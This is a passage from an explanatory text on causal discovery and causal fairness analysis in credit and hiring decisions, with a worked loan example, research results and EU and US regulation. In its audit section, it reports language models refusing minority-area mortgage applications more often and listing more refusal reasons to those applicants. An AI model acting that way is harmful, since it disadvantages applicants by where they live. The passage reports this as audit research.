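### What non-normal noise adds

The tests of FADO showed that noise that is not normally distributed can reveal an arrow's direction. LiNGAM, one of the methods in those tests, assumes that every variable is a linear combination of its causes plus independent, non-normal noise. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this assumption makes the whole graph identifiable, which is impossible with normal noise.

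To see why, suppose that every applicant's income is 1.41 above or below average, and that the noise in savings is +0.71 or −0.71. The variances and correlations are the same as before. In the true equation, savings = 0.5 × income + noise, the noise is still unrelated to income.

In the reverse equation, income = savings + noise, the noise must be 0 when savings are 1.41 above or below average, and +1.41 or −1.41 when savings are average. The noise is uncorrelated with savings, but its size depends on them, so the reverse equation violates the assumption of independent noise. With normal distributions, zero correlation would imply independence, and both equations would satisfy the assumption. LiNGAM therefore cannot help with the original loan data.

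### What hidden common causes take away

The FCI algorithm extends PC to data with hidden common causes, and its output supports weaker causal conclusions. An arrow X → Y means X causes Y, directly or through other variables. A double-headed arrow X ↔ Y means neither causes the other and a hidden variable affects both. A small circle at the end of a line means the data do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there.

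If the bank has recorded only income, savings and repayment, FCI would generally put circles at both ends of every line. Each pair stays correlated when the third variable is held fixed, so FCI has no independence from which to infer a direction. The bank already knows that the three variables are connected, and it would learn nothing more from the graph.

### How accurate discovered graphs are

In *FoundCause* (2026), Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan tested 18 existing methods and their own, also called FoundCause, on 14 real and partly simulated datasets with reference graphs. Like FADO, their method is a network trained in advance on simulated causal models. The table gives average F1 scores, which are close to 1 only if a method finds most of the real links and draws few false ones.

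| Method | F1 for arrows | F1 for links, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| GES (searches for the best-scoring graph) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| FCI | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| PC | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Simple correlation | 0.30 | 0.46 |

All these methods are better at finding links than their direction. DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, did no better on arrows than simple correlation, which suggests that its assumptions seldom held. No method was best on every dataset.

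Blöbaum and colleagues also tested methods on 102 pairs of real variables with a known causal direction. DirectLiNGAM chose the correct direction in 49 per cent of cases, about the same as chance, and FoundCause in 76.5 per cent. PC and FCI could not be tested because they cannot distinguish the two directions when there are only two variables.

Scores for finding hidden common causes were far lower. When the researchers removed a random 15 per cent of the variables from each of the 14 datasets, FoundCause scored an F1 of 0.087 at identifying the pairs of variables confounded by a removed one, and FCI scored 0.064. The bank therefore could not rely on either method to detect an unrecorded common cause such as tenure.

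An algorithm can also find every real link and still produce a misleading graph. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) compared five algorithms on simulated brain scans with known causes. They all found the true relationships, but in one scenario 91 per cent of PC's links and 67 per cent of LiNGAM's were false.

### Language models as a source of graphs

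A language model can propose arrows from the names and descriptions of variables, without any data. Early results looked excellent, but Srivastava and colleagues showed that models such as GPT-4 had memorised many of the test graphs. Given only a benchmark's name, a model could list every variable in three of six standard benchmarks, which it could not have done by reasoning. The same test gave a score of zero on four graphs published after the models' training data ended.

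Memorisation greatly raised the apparent accuracy. One method based on a language model had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, a small benchmark graph about lung disease that predates the models' training, but only 0.54 on the new Alzheimer's graph. Starting PC from the model's answers raised the F1 on the Alzheimer's graph to 0.67.

Memorisation varies between models and benchmarks. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano recited the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four other networks. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, looked for signs that memorised graphs explained its results and found none.

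*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether access to scientific papers helps a language model identify causal relationships. The study gave one model a search tool over more than 2,500 articles, after removing the two that contained the answers. It then scored the model against two expert-drawn graphs, one about the energy that children with cerebral palsy use when walking and one about how their gait changes after surgery.

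| Method | F1, energy use | F1, gait |
|---|---|---|
| PC (data only) | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash with the best search method | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The articles helped with one graph but not the other. Batool and colleagues point out that papers often describe associations, indirect effects or different clinical conditions, none of which justifies a direct arrow. Even in the best result, 0.83, about 27 per cent of the arrows drawn were false.

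Stronger models now exist and may score higher, but these scores measure agreement with experts, who disagree among themselves. The bank could learn from a model trained on a wide range of writing about household finances that income usually raises savings, but not whether its own customers are an exception.

### Learning a graph that includes the model's output

Causal discovery can also help explain a model whose inputs have no everyday meaning. A person who asks why a network classified a photograph as an oriole wants to hear about the wings or the beak, not pixels. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes labelling each image with such features, adding the network's output as another variable, and running FCI on the resulting table. The only causal knowledge required is that the output does not affect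 what is in the image.

Hidden common causes matter when the explanation is about labelled features of an image, but not when it is about the model's own inputs. The network receives the whole image, while the list of labelled features is almost certainly incomplete. If lighting affects the output and nobody has labelled it, any labelled feature that tends to occur with certain lighting will seem important.

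FCI can draw three kinds of line between a feature and the output. An arrow means the feature causes the output, a double-headed arrow means the two are merely associated, and a line with a circle at the feature's end means the feature may be a cause.

Sani and his co-authors tested this on simulated images containing bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier that used only horizontal and vertical bars, then left horizontal bars off the list of features. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely, so triangles were associated with the output. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and joined triangles to the output with a double-headed arrow.

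The researchers could rule out triangles as a cause of the output because circles made triangles more likely but had no relation to the output. If triangles influenced the output, circles would be related to it through them. The researchers also learned from the double-headed arrow that an important feature was missing from their list.

They then tried two real networks. One sorted 3,538 bird photographs into nine groups with 87 per cent accuracy. Across 50 random resamples of the data, the features that FCI most consistently marked as causes or possible causes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. The other network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75 per cent accuracy. Over 100 resamples, the features marked most consistently were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration (abnormal material in the lungs), all of which make medical sense. The standard methods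 LIME and SHAP highlighted regions of the same images, but highlighting a wing does not show whether its shape or its pattern mattered.

The simulated test is stronger evidence than the real ones, because nobody knows which features the real networks used. The X-ray data set was also small, with 120 images with pneumonia and 120 for which the radiologist had reported no findings. Every labelled finding therefore occurred only in the pneumonia images, which makes it hard to separate a finding's influence from that of any other difference between the two groups.

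A more convincing test would change one feature in an image and check the output. Sani and colleagues describe researchers who had the same skin images with and without highlighting and found that the highlighting affected whether a commercial network classified a lesion as cancerous. For most features, this test requires a realistic altered image, whereas an auditor using FCI needs only existing images and the network's outputs for them, not access to the network.

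Salgado and colleagues apply FCI to real outcomes, such as who survived the *Titanic*, and likewise assume that the outcome affects none of the features. That assumption is true by construction for a model's output on a fixed image, but it can be false for a real outcome, as in the breakfast example, where diabetes raises blood glucose.

### What a wrong arrow costs

The refused applicant from earlier, with average income and savings, has a score of 0 and needs 3. The table shows what the bank would advise under each of three graphs and what would actually happen to the score if the applicant followed that advice.

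| Graph the bank uses | Raise advised | Real score after the raise | Extra savings advised | Real score after saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income → savings (correct) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Savings → income (reversed) | 6 | 9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| No arrow | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the arrow is missing, the bank tells the applicant to get a raise three times as large as necessary, but the advice still works. Reversing the arrow is worse. The bank then expects 1.2 more in savings to bring 1.2 more in income, for a score of 0.5 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.2 = 3. But income stays the same, the score reaches only 2.4, and the bank refuses the applicant again.

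Both errors would also lead the bank to conclude that a raise has no effect on repayment, because income helps repayment only through savings. The true effect is 1.0 per unit. With the arrow reversed, the bank would also treat income as a consequence of savings and not hold it fixed, so it would estimate the effect of savings on repayment as 2.5 instead of 2.

The missing arrow is easier to detect than the reversed one. A graph with no connection between income and savings implies that they are uncorrelated, but their correlation is 0.71, so a defender of that graph would have to add a hidden common cause. The graph with the reversed arrow fits the bank's records of income and savings perfectly. Data on tenure could reveal the error, because tenure and savings would be uncorrelated if both caused income, and their correlation is 0.5. But this test assumes that tenure affects income. If people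 stay longer in well-paid jobs, the reverse chain in the earlier table becomes a serious possibility.

Errors in a graph also change results on real data. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) used heart-failure data to measure how a protected attribute relates to an outcome. The algorithms PC and FCI each found only 7 of the 27 links in the benchmark graph. Replacing the benchmark with FCI's graph turned the estimate of the part of the association due to confounding negative.

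### Sensitivity analysis

If the bank is unsure of its graph, it can calculate how much its conclusions depend on the doubtful parts, most simply by repeating the analysis with every plausible graph. Here, one more unit of income raises the score by 1.5 if income affects savings and by 0.5 if it does not. If the bank cannot choose between the graphs, it should report both numbers.

Another approach is to add a hidden common cause and vary its strength. Suppose family wealth, with a variance of 1, raises both income and savings by 0.5 per unit. Wealth then contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to their covariance of 1, leaving 0.75. The effect of income on savings falls from 0.5 to 0.75 / 2 = 0.375, and the effect of a one-unit raise on the score falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The applicant would need a raise of 2.4, so the raise of 2 that the bank originally advised would be too small.

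To explain the whole correlation, the hidden cause would have to account for at least half of the variation in both income and savings. If no such cause seems likely, the bank can be fairly confident that income affects savings to some extent, though not that the effect is exactly 0.5. This calculation assumes that savings do not affect income.

Repeating the analysis on random resamples, as Sani and colleagues did, shows only which arrows depend on the particular cases in the sample. An arrow that is wrong because of a hidden common cause can appear in every resample.

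### Is explainable AI "causality in disguise"?

The difficulty of finding the right graph is a problem for anyone who thinks that every explanation needs one. Karimi takes this position and argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the causal model that would settle their disputes. He sorts the field into six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
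2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did it make this decision?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

An answer counts as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model implies. Karimi's sufficiency theorem is that full access to the true model is enough to answer all six questions, provided that the model has no cycles or unmeasured confounders and its noise variables are well defined. The necessity theorem is that any model that differs from the true one, in even one equation or in the noise distribution, gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one question.

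The sufficiency theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a correct answer, and it doesn't address whether people can understand that answer. Anyone with a neural network's code already has its exact equations, yet people still struggle to explain what the network does. Karimi accepts that even a perfect causal model of pixels would not help people unless someone translated it into concepts they use.

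The necessity theorem explicitly assumes that the six questions are "separating", which means that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them. The theorem follows directly from this assumption, because a wrong model differs from the true one and so gives a wrong answer to at least one question. The main issue is therefore whether the assumption holds.

Karimi defends this assumption for equivalent graphs. Two such graphs share the same distribution of data, so questions 1 and 2 have the same answers for both. He argues that at least one arrow differs, and that an intervention or counterfactual involving that arrow will have different results. This is true of interventions on the real variables, but questions 3 to 6, as worded, are about a predictive model and its inputs. If "the input had been different" means a different number in the income field, the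 bank's score changes by 0.5 per unit whether income raises savings or savings raise income. All six answers are then the same for two different causal models, and the assumption fails.

If the questions also cover changes to real income, their answers distinguish these two graphs. Even then, some models differ only in notation. For example, we could replace the noise U₂ in the savings equation with 0.5 W, where W is twice U₂. This changes the equation and the noise distribution, but no prediction about income and savings, including any counterfactual. Only a question about W itself could distinguish the two models. If question 2 is about the noise variables and equations, the theorem shows little more than that describing the true model requires the true model.

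The theorem also concerns the six questions as a set, and several of them can be answered individually without the whole model. An engineer can find the 0.5 without any causal graph of the applicants, and the bank can estimate the average effect of income on repayment without knowing any individual's noise. Karimi writes that the causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's purpose, and that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies.

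Karimi also concedes that nobody is likely to have the true model. In his view the theorems describe an ideal to approximate, like the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor possible in principle, which researchers rarely have either. He adds that even a partial causal model can remain useful when conditions change, because usually only one mechanism changes at a time. If employers stopped rewarding long tenure, for example, the best coefficient on income in the bank's score would fall from 0.5 to 0, but savings would still raise repayment by 2 per unit.

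The comparison with prediction has a weakness, because testing on new data can show which of two predictors is closer to the ideal but not which of two equivalent causal graphs is better. Equivalent graphs fit new data equally well, so choosing between them takes an experiment or outside knowledge. A nearly correct graph also doesn't guarantee nearly correct explanations, since a single reversed arrow was enough to make the bank's savings advice fail. Karimi lists as an open research question whether we can bound the harm that errors in causal discovery do to explanations.

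Karimi also discusses the objection that people do not reason in structural equations. They understand the physical world in terms of objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction, and they ask what would have happened if an object had been absent or a reasonable person had acted differently. A rejected applicant might well ask whether a reasonable loan officer would have approved the loan, but the loan graph has no variable for that. Karimi suggests adding layers of more abstract variables that match how people think, but acknowledges that this research is unfinished and that critics may be right to want different tools.

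This objection weakens Karimi's theorems more than his general thesis. The applicant is still asking what would have happened under other circumstances, which is a causal question, and Karimi presents structural models as only one framework for answering such questions. But both theorems define a correct answer as whatever the true structural model implies, so they do not cover a question that no structural model can express.

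## Tracing discrimination along causal paths

A bank that wants to treat two groups of applicants equally might delete group membership from its data, but membership could still affect the score through other features, like the income column deleted earlier. Suppose that belonging to group B rather than group A lowers job tenure by one unit, and that everything else in the loan example stays the same. On average, members of group B then earn one unit less and save half a unit less, so the same formula gives them a score that is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 lower, although group membership was never an input.

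Their real repayment is 2 units lower, 1 because of shorter tenure and 1 because of lower savings. A bank that used group membership would predict this gap of 2, so leaving group membership out removes only a quarter of it.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) found large gaps of this kind in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The study used the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by that of other applicants. Logistic regression, a simple standard model, had a ratio of 0.67 when it did not use sensitive attributes. A neural network predicted defaults more accurately but had a ratio of 0.58. Giving some past cases more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 with little loss of accuracy.

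The ratio measures how large a disparity is but not which causal path produced it. A ratio of 0.67 could result from real differences in debt or from a postcode that acts as a proxy for ethnicity, and raising it to 0.85 would not show which of these the lender had offset.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a causal standard for individual decisions. A predictor is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to a different group:

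P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, X is the person's other features, U is the noise and Ŷ is the prediction. The subscript A ← a′ means that an intervention sets the attribute to a′. The equation must hold for every prediction y and every group a′. Equal averages would not be enough, because a predictor could treat half of a group much too harshly and the other half much too leniently and still produce equal averages.

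The three-step counterfactual procedure shows that the bank's score fails this standard. If we hold the noise fixed for any member of group B and change their group to A, tenure and income each rise by 1, savings rise by 0.5, and the score rises by 1.5.

A prediction always passes if it uses only quantities that the protected attribute does not affect. Income and savings both depend on the group, but U₂, the part of savings not explained by income, does not. The bank could use 2 U₂, which equals 2 S − I, but this score would penalise people for earning more. Alternatively, it could add 1.5 points to the score of everyone in group B. That would keep the ranking within each group, but the bank would have to use group membership, which it had deleted.

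Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A premium based only on colour therefore overcharges members of that race. Adding race to a linear model removes the overcharge, because the insurer can then take race into account when estimating aggression from colour.

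They also tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exams and earlier grades. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.873 with race and sex as inputs, 0.894 without them, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. The loss of accuracy was small, but the last two models are fair only if their causal assumptions are correct. The more accurate of the two used the parts of exam scores and grades that race and sex did not predict. This approach treats every difference between the groups as an effect of race or sex.

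In the loan example, adding 1.5 points would make the bank overestimate group B's repayment by 2 on average. Kusner and colleagues accept such errors on principle, because the outcome itself may reflect penalties for things outside people's control, but a lender that has to cover its losses may not accept them.

### Effects along chosen paths

Counterfactual fairness blocks every path from the protected attribute to the prediction. A path-specific effect instead measures what a change of group does along chosen paths while the others carry no change. Two paths lead from group membership to the bank's score:

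| Path | Part of the gap |
|---|---|
| Group → tenure → income → score | 0.5 |
| Group → tenure → income → savings → score | 1.0 |

An auditor might accept the path through savings, because savings help people repay, but object to the path through income, because income is only a proxy for tenure. Deleting income and retraining the model would not remove the full 0.5, because the new score, 2.5 S, would leave a gap of 1.25 instead of 1.0.

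### Splitting a gap into three parts

Few auditors know every arrow in the causal graph, so *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) requires them only to sort the variables into four groups: the protected attribute X, the decision or outcome Y, the mediators W that X may affect, and the confounders Z that are related to X but not affected by it. The arrows within W and within Z can remain unknown, but hidden common causes between the groups would require further assumptions.

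The observed gap, E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀], then splits into three parts. One common version of the formulas is:

- Direct: E[Y under do(x₁), with W as under do(x₀)] − E[Y under do(x₀)]
- Indirect: E[Y under do(x₁)] − E[Y under do(x₁), with W as under do(x₀)]
- Spurious: the observed gap minus the direct and indirect parts

In the loan example, the direct part is 0 and the indirect part is 1.5. If group B instead had shorter tenure only because its members were younger, and group membership had no effect on age, the whole 1.5 would be spurious, although the score and the gap would be the same.

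Plečko and Bareinboim show why the split matters with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In one model, men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, and science applicants are 70 points more likely to be admitted, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In another, the university favours men by 14 points. Both models produce the same overall gap, but admission rates within departments distinguish them, because men and women who apply to the same department have equal chances only in the first.

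Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, studied deaths among about a million intensive-care patients in Australia and 38,844 in a Boston hospital. The table shows the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, in percentage points. The minority patients were Indigenous in Australia and African-American in Boston.

| Data | Observed gap | Spurious | Indirect | Direct |
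|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.4 | 1.8 | −2.7 | 0.5 |
| Boston | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 1.0 |

The observed gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. The spurious part favours minority patients mainly because they were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia. The indirect part disadvantages them because they had worse chronic health and more often arrived as emergencies.

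The direct part seems to show that belonging to a minority protects patients. Plečko and colleagues suspected that it reflected who gets into intensive care. Indigenous Australians were 182 per cent more likely than others to be admitted for a medical (non-surgical) reason, possibly because poor access to primary care let preventable conditions get worse. If so, poor earlier care brought more minority patients with treatable illnesses into intensive care, which lowered the group's death rate there and made minority status look protective.

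A direct effect therefore includes everything that the listed mediators leave out. The same caution applies to *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), which analysed a standard income dataset. The share of people with low incomes was about 19 percentage points higher among women than among men, and the analysis attributed about 16 of those points to a direct effect of gender.

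Even the signs of these effects can depend on the graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* reports such a reversal for the effects of gender on death in heart-failure data. With an expert's graph, the direct effect was −6.9 per cent and the indirect effect −4.5 per cent. With a graph inferred by the FCI algorithm, they were +3.2 and +5.0 per cent. With only 299 patients, the direct effects were indistinguishable from zero, so chance may explain part of the reversal. But the FCI graph also turned all but one of the expert's mediators into confounders.

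### Deciding which paths are acceptable

After measuring the paths, an auditor has to decide which of them count as discrimination. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) do this for hiring. They treat education and work experience as legitimate mediators because these are relevant to the job, and names and addresses as proxies for race or gender. They add that whether a path is fair is a normative question, and that the answer can vary between countries and industries. The French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and similarly holds that discrimination involves a normative judgement that depends on context.

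This judgement does not follow from the formulas, because they contain no information about what people owe one another. Group B's gap of 1.5 is the same whether its members have short tenure because employers lay them off first or because they prefer to change jobs often. Many people would object to the path through tenure only in the first case. Others could accept the same arrows and numbers but say that the bank did not cause the layoffs and may still use accurate predictors of repayment.

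A relevant mediator can itself be the product of discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Historical segregation affects where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, even if their residents break the law no more often than people elsewhere. An analysis that treats neighbourhood as a legitimate mediator would not count the effect of unequal policing as discrimination.

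Mortgage lending raises the same problem. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, analysed 89,465 applications in New York State and estimated that being Black raised the chance of refusal by 7.9 percentage points. About 6.1 points came from differences in finances such as debt and income, which past inequality has shaped, and 1.9 were a direct effect of race. Whether most of the gap is excusable or almost none of it depends on whether the finances count as legitimate grounds for refusal.

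The split is doubtful, however. Rajamanickam had no credit scores and estimated them partly from lenders' reasons for refusal, so the scores, which the analysis treats as a cause of the decision, partly depend on it. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both finances and refusals, but the paper lists several, including inherited wealth.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

All these calculations rely on a hypothetical intervention that sets a person's race or sex. Some statisticians hold that only things that someone could in principle manipulate have well-defined causal effects. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes two responses. VanderWeele and Robinson recommend studying factors that people can change, such as education. Researchers who follow Pearl reply that a well-specified model is enough to define a causal effect, since the moon causes tides even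 though nobody can move it. Kusner and colleagues regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible on its own.

Another objection is that race is not separate from its supposed effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann developed this argument, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) sets it out. If race consists partly of social norms about names, schools and neighbourhoods, nobody can change race while holding those things fixed. A white applicant named Jamal who went to Howard University, a historically Black institution, would differ in more than race from a Black applicant with the same name and degree, because the name and degree would also mean something different.

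A common reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed, is to study perceived race. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change the name on an application and see how an employer responds. This works well when a person or a language model reads the name. It doesn't help with the bank's formula, which has no input for group membership. Perceived membership therefore has no effect on the score, but the gap of 1.5 remains.

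Mossé and colleagues prefer to treat race as a higher-level description of many social and natural attributes, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. Changing race then means changing some of those attributes, and the researcher has to state which ones. This answers the objection that race cannot appear in a causal model, but the researcher still has to justify the choice of attributes.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows how much that choice can change the estimated effect. One comparison holds all other traits equal, and another lets them vary with race as they do in society. In the bank example, the first compares members of groups A and B with the same income and savings and gives a difference of 0, while the second compares typical members and gives 1.5. Leavitt argues that both are causal effects on the decision-maker. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Hispanic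 voters showed no preference for Hispanic candidates under the first comparison and a clear preference under the second.

### Recent audits of language models

Most audits of language models for discrimination vary one attribute and hold all else equal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 14 models the same résumés under different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every tested model released since July 2024 showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names. The test measures only the response to a name, so a model could pass it and still favour one group because of differences in experience that come from earlier discrimination.

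Yu and colleagues also tried to capture those paths. They built 60,884 artificial résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with race and gender roughly as they do in reality. They then had the résumés scored by mostly small models from 2025 or earlier. In 6 of 120 tests, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have missed both.

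In 80 of the tests, the résumés gave no race or gender and had no photograph, yet 49 of those tests showed a direct effect. A model can respond only to what a résumé contains, so this "direct" effect must have come through details that the measured mediators missed. Names are a possible source, since the researchers merged variables with many values into broader categories.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested only the path through neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many minority residents and changed the location of each to a mostly White area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompt stated the minority share of the area's population. Three of four small open models refused the original versions significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was 20.6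 percentage points, for mostly Hispanic areas in New York.

Like other tests that change only a model's inputs, this one needs no causal graph. But it covers only the last step of the path, so it leaves out how race affects where people live. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up did not reliably reduce the gaps.

The fourth model made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons for the version in the minority area, so an applicant there would have had more to fix before applying again.

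## What regulators and courts require

Lenders give reasons for refusing credit partly because the law often requires them to. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires this statement to be specific and to give the "principal reason(s)", so a bank can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low.

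Under the official commentary on Regulation B, these are reasons for the model's output. They must relate to factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender must disclose them even if the applicant cannot see how they bear on creditworthiness. The bank in the loan example could therefore name income and savings but not job tenure, although income earns points of its own only because of tenure.

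The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the points an applicant earned on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. For a linear score, the first comparison gives exactly the marginal Shapley values.

The two methods give different results for the refused applicant with average income and savings. Compared with all applicants, this person lost no points on either factor, so the first method gives no reason for the refusal. Applicants who score exactly 3 have an average income of 1.38 and average savings of 1.15. Compared with them, the applicant lost 2.31 points on savings and 0.69 on income, so the second method gives savings as the main reason.

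Lenders may use other methods if the results are substantially similar. That condition could rule out some causal explanations. For the borrower whose income and savings are each one unit below average, savings ranks first under both marginal and causal Shapley values. Root-cause-first values attribute 1.5 of the missing points to income and 1 to savings, so a bank that used them would report income as the principal reason instead.

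### A right to know the "logic involved"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU Court of Justice considered what a company must provide in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good. The agency told CK her score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling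 accepted the explanation, although the agency had added nothing to it.

CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert said this included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check the result, the agency would also have to list scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

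The Court of Justice put more weight on whether the person can understand the explanation. It held that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that shows people which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result.

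The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The court's remark about varying the data supports the use of counterfactual explanations, but "could be appropriate" does not mean that one is always enough. The remark is also about changes to the data rather than changes in the person's life. The bank could tell the refused applicant that an income of 6 would have led to approval. The court's wording does not require the bank to add that a raise of 2 would be enough if savings changed in response, or to say whether the applicant would be more likely to repay after a raise.

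### When a person makes the final decision

The right at issue in CK's case covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", while Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses.

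This is a causal question about one decision, and the score is only one possible cause. Suppose a clerk refuses an application because of a recorded default and would have refused it whatever the score. An account of how income and savings produced the score would then not explain the refusal. To describe the system's role accurately, the bank needs to know how its clerks respond to scores, which it could find out by giving them test files that differ only in the score.

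Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date, although lawmakers postponed much of the Act shortly before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main obligations for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed.

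The partial postponement creates two difficulties. First, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so a bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, and that lawmakers meant to delay the technical obligations, not this right. Second, *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, says that these organisations depend on the system's provider for the information they need to write an explanation. The provider's duty to supply that information is also postponed.

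Borrowers have a further right under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, a consumer can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the processing and its "effects on the decision". The consumer can also state their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

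Like Article 86, this provision concerns how the automated assessment affected one decision. It also lets the applicant act on the explanation. For example, an applicant who learns that the refusal depended on recorded savings of zero can show the reviewer a bank statement.

### Why supervisors want causes, and where they accept less

The EU regulation of 2026 lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency among the risks of AI systems. Causal information can help with each of these risks.

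A model is robust if it still predicts well when conditions change. If employers stopped rewarding long tenure, applicants with an income of 2 would repay one unit less than the bank's score predicted, because their high income would no longer indicate long tenure. Tests on past data would not have revealed this weakness. A supervisor who knew why income raises the score could ask the bank to monitor the link between income and tenure.

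Transparency matters because people often need an explanation before they can hold anyone responsible. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says the right to explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or taking legal action. For this purpose, an explanation has to identify what produced the decision. A plausible general account of creditworthiness would not tell CK whether someone had made a mistake in her case.

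To investigate bias, including by path analysis of a gap between groups, a bank needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many banks avoid collecting such data. The 2026 regulation therefore allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. The new provision permits this work but does not require it (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

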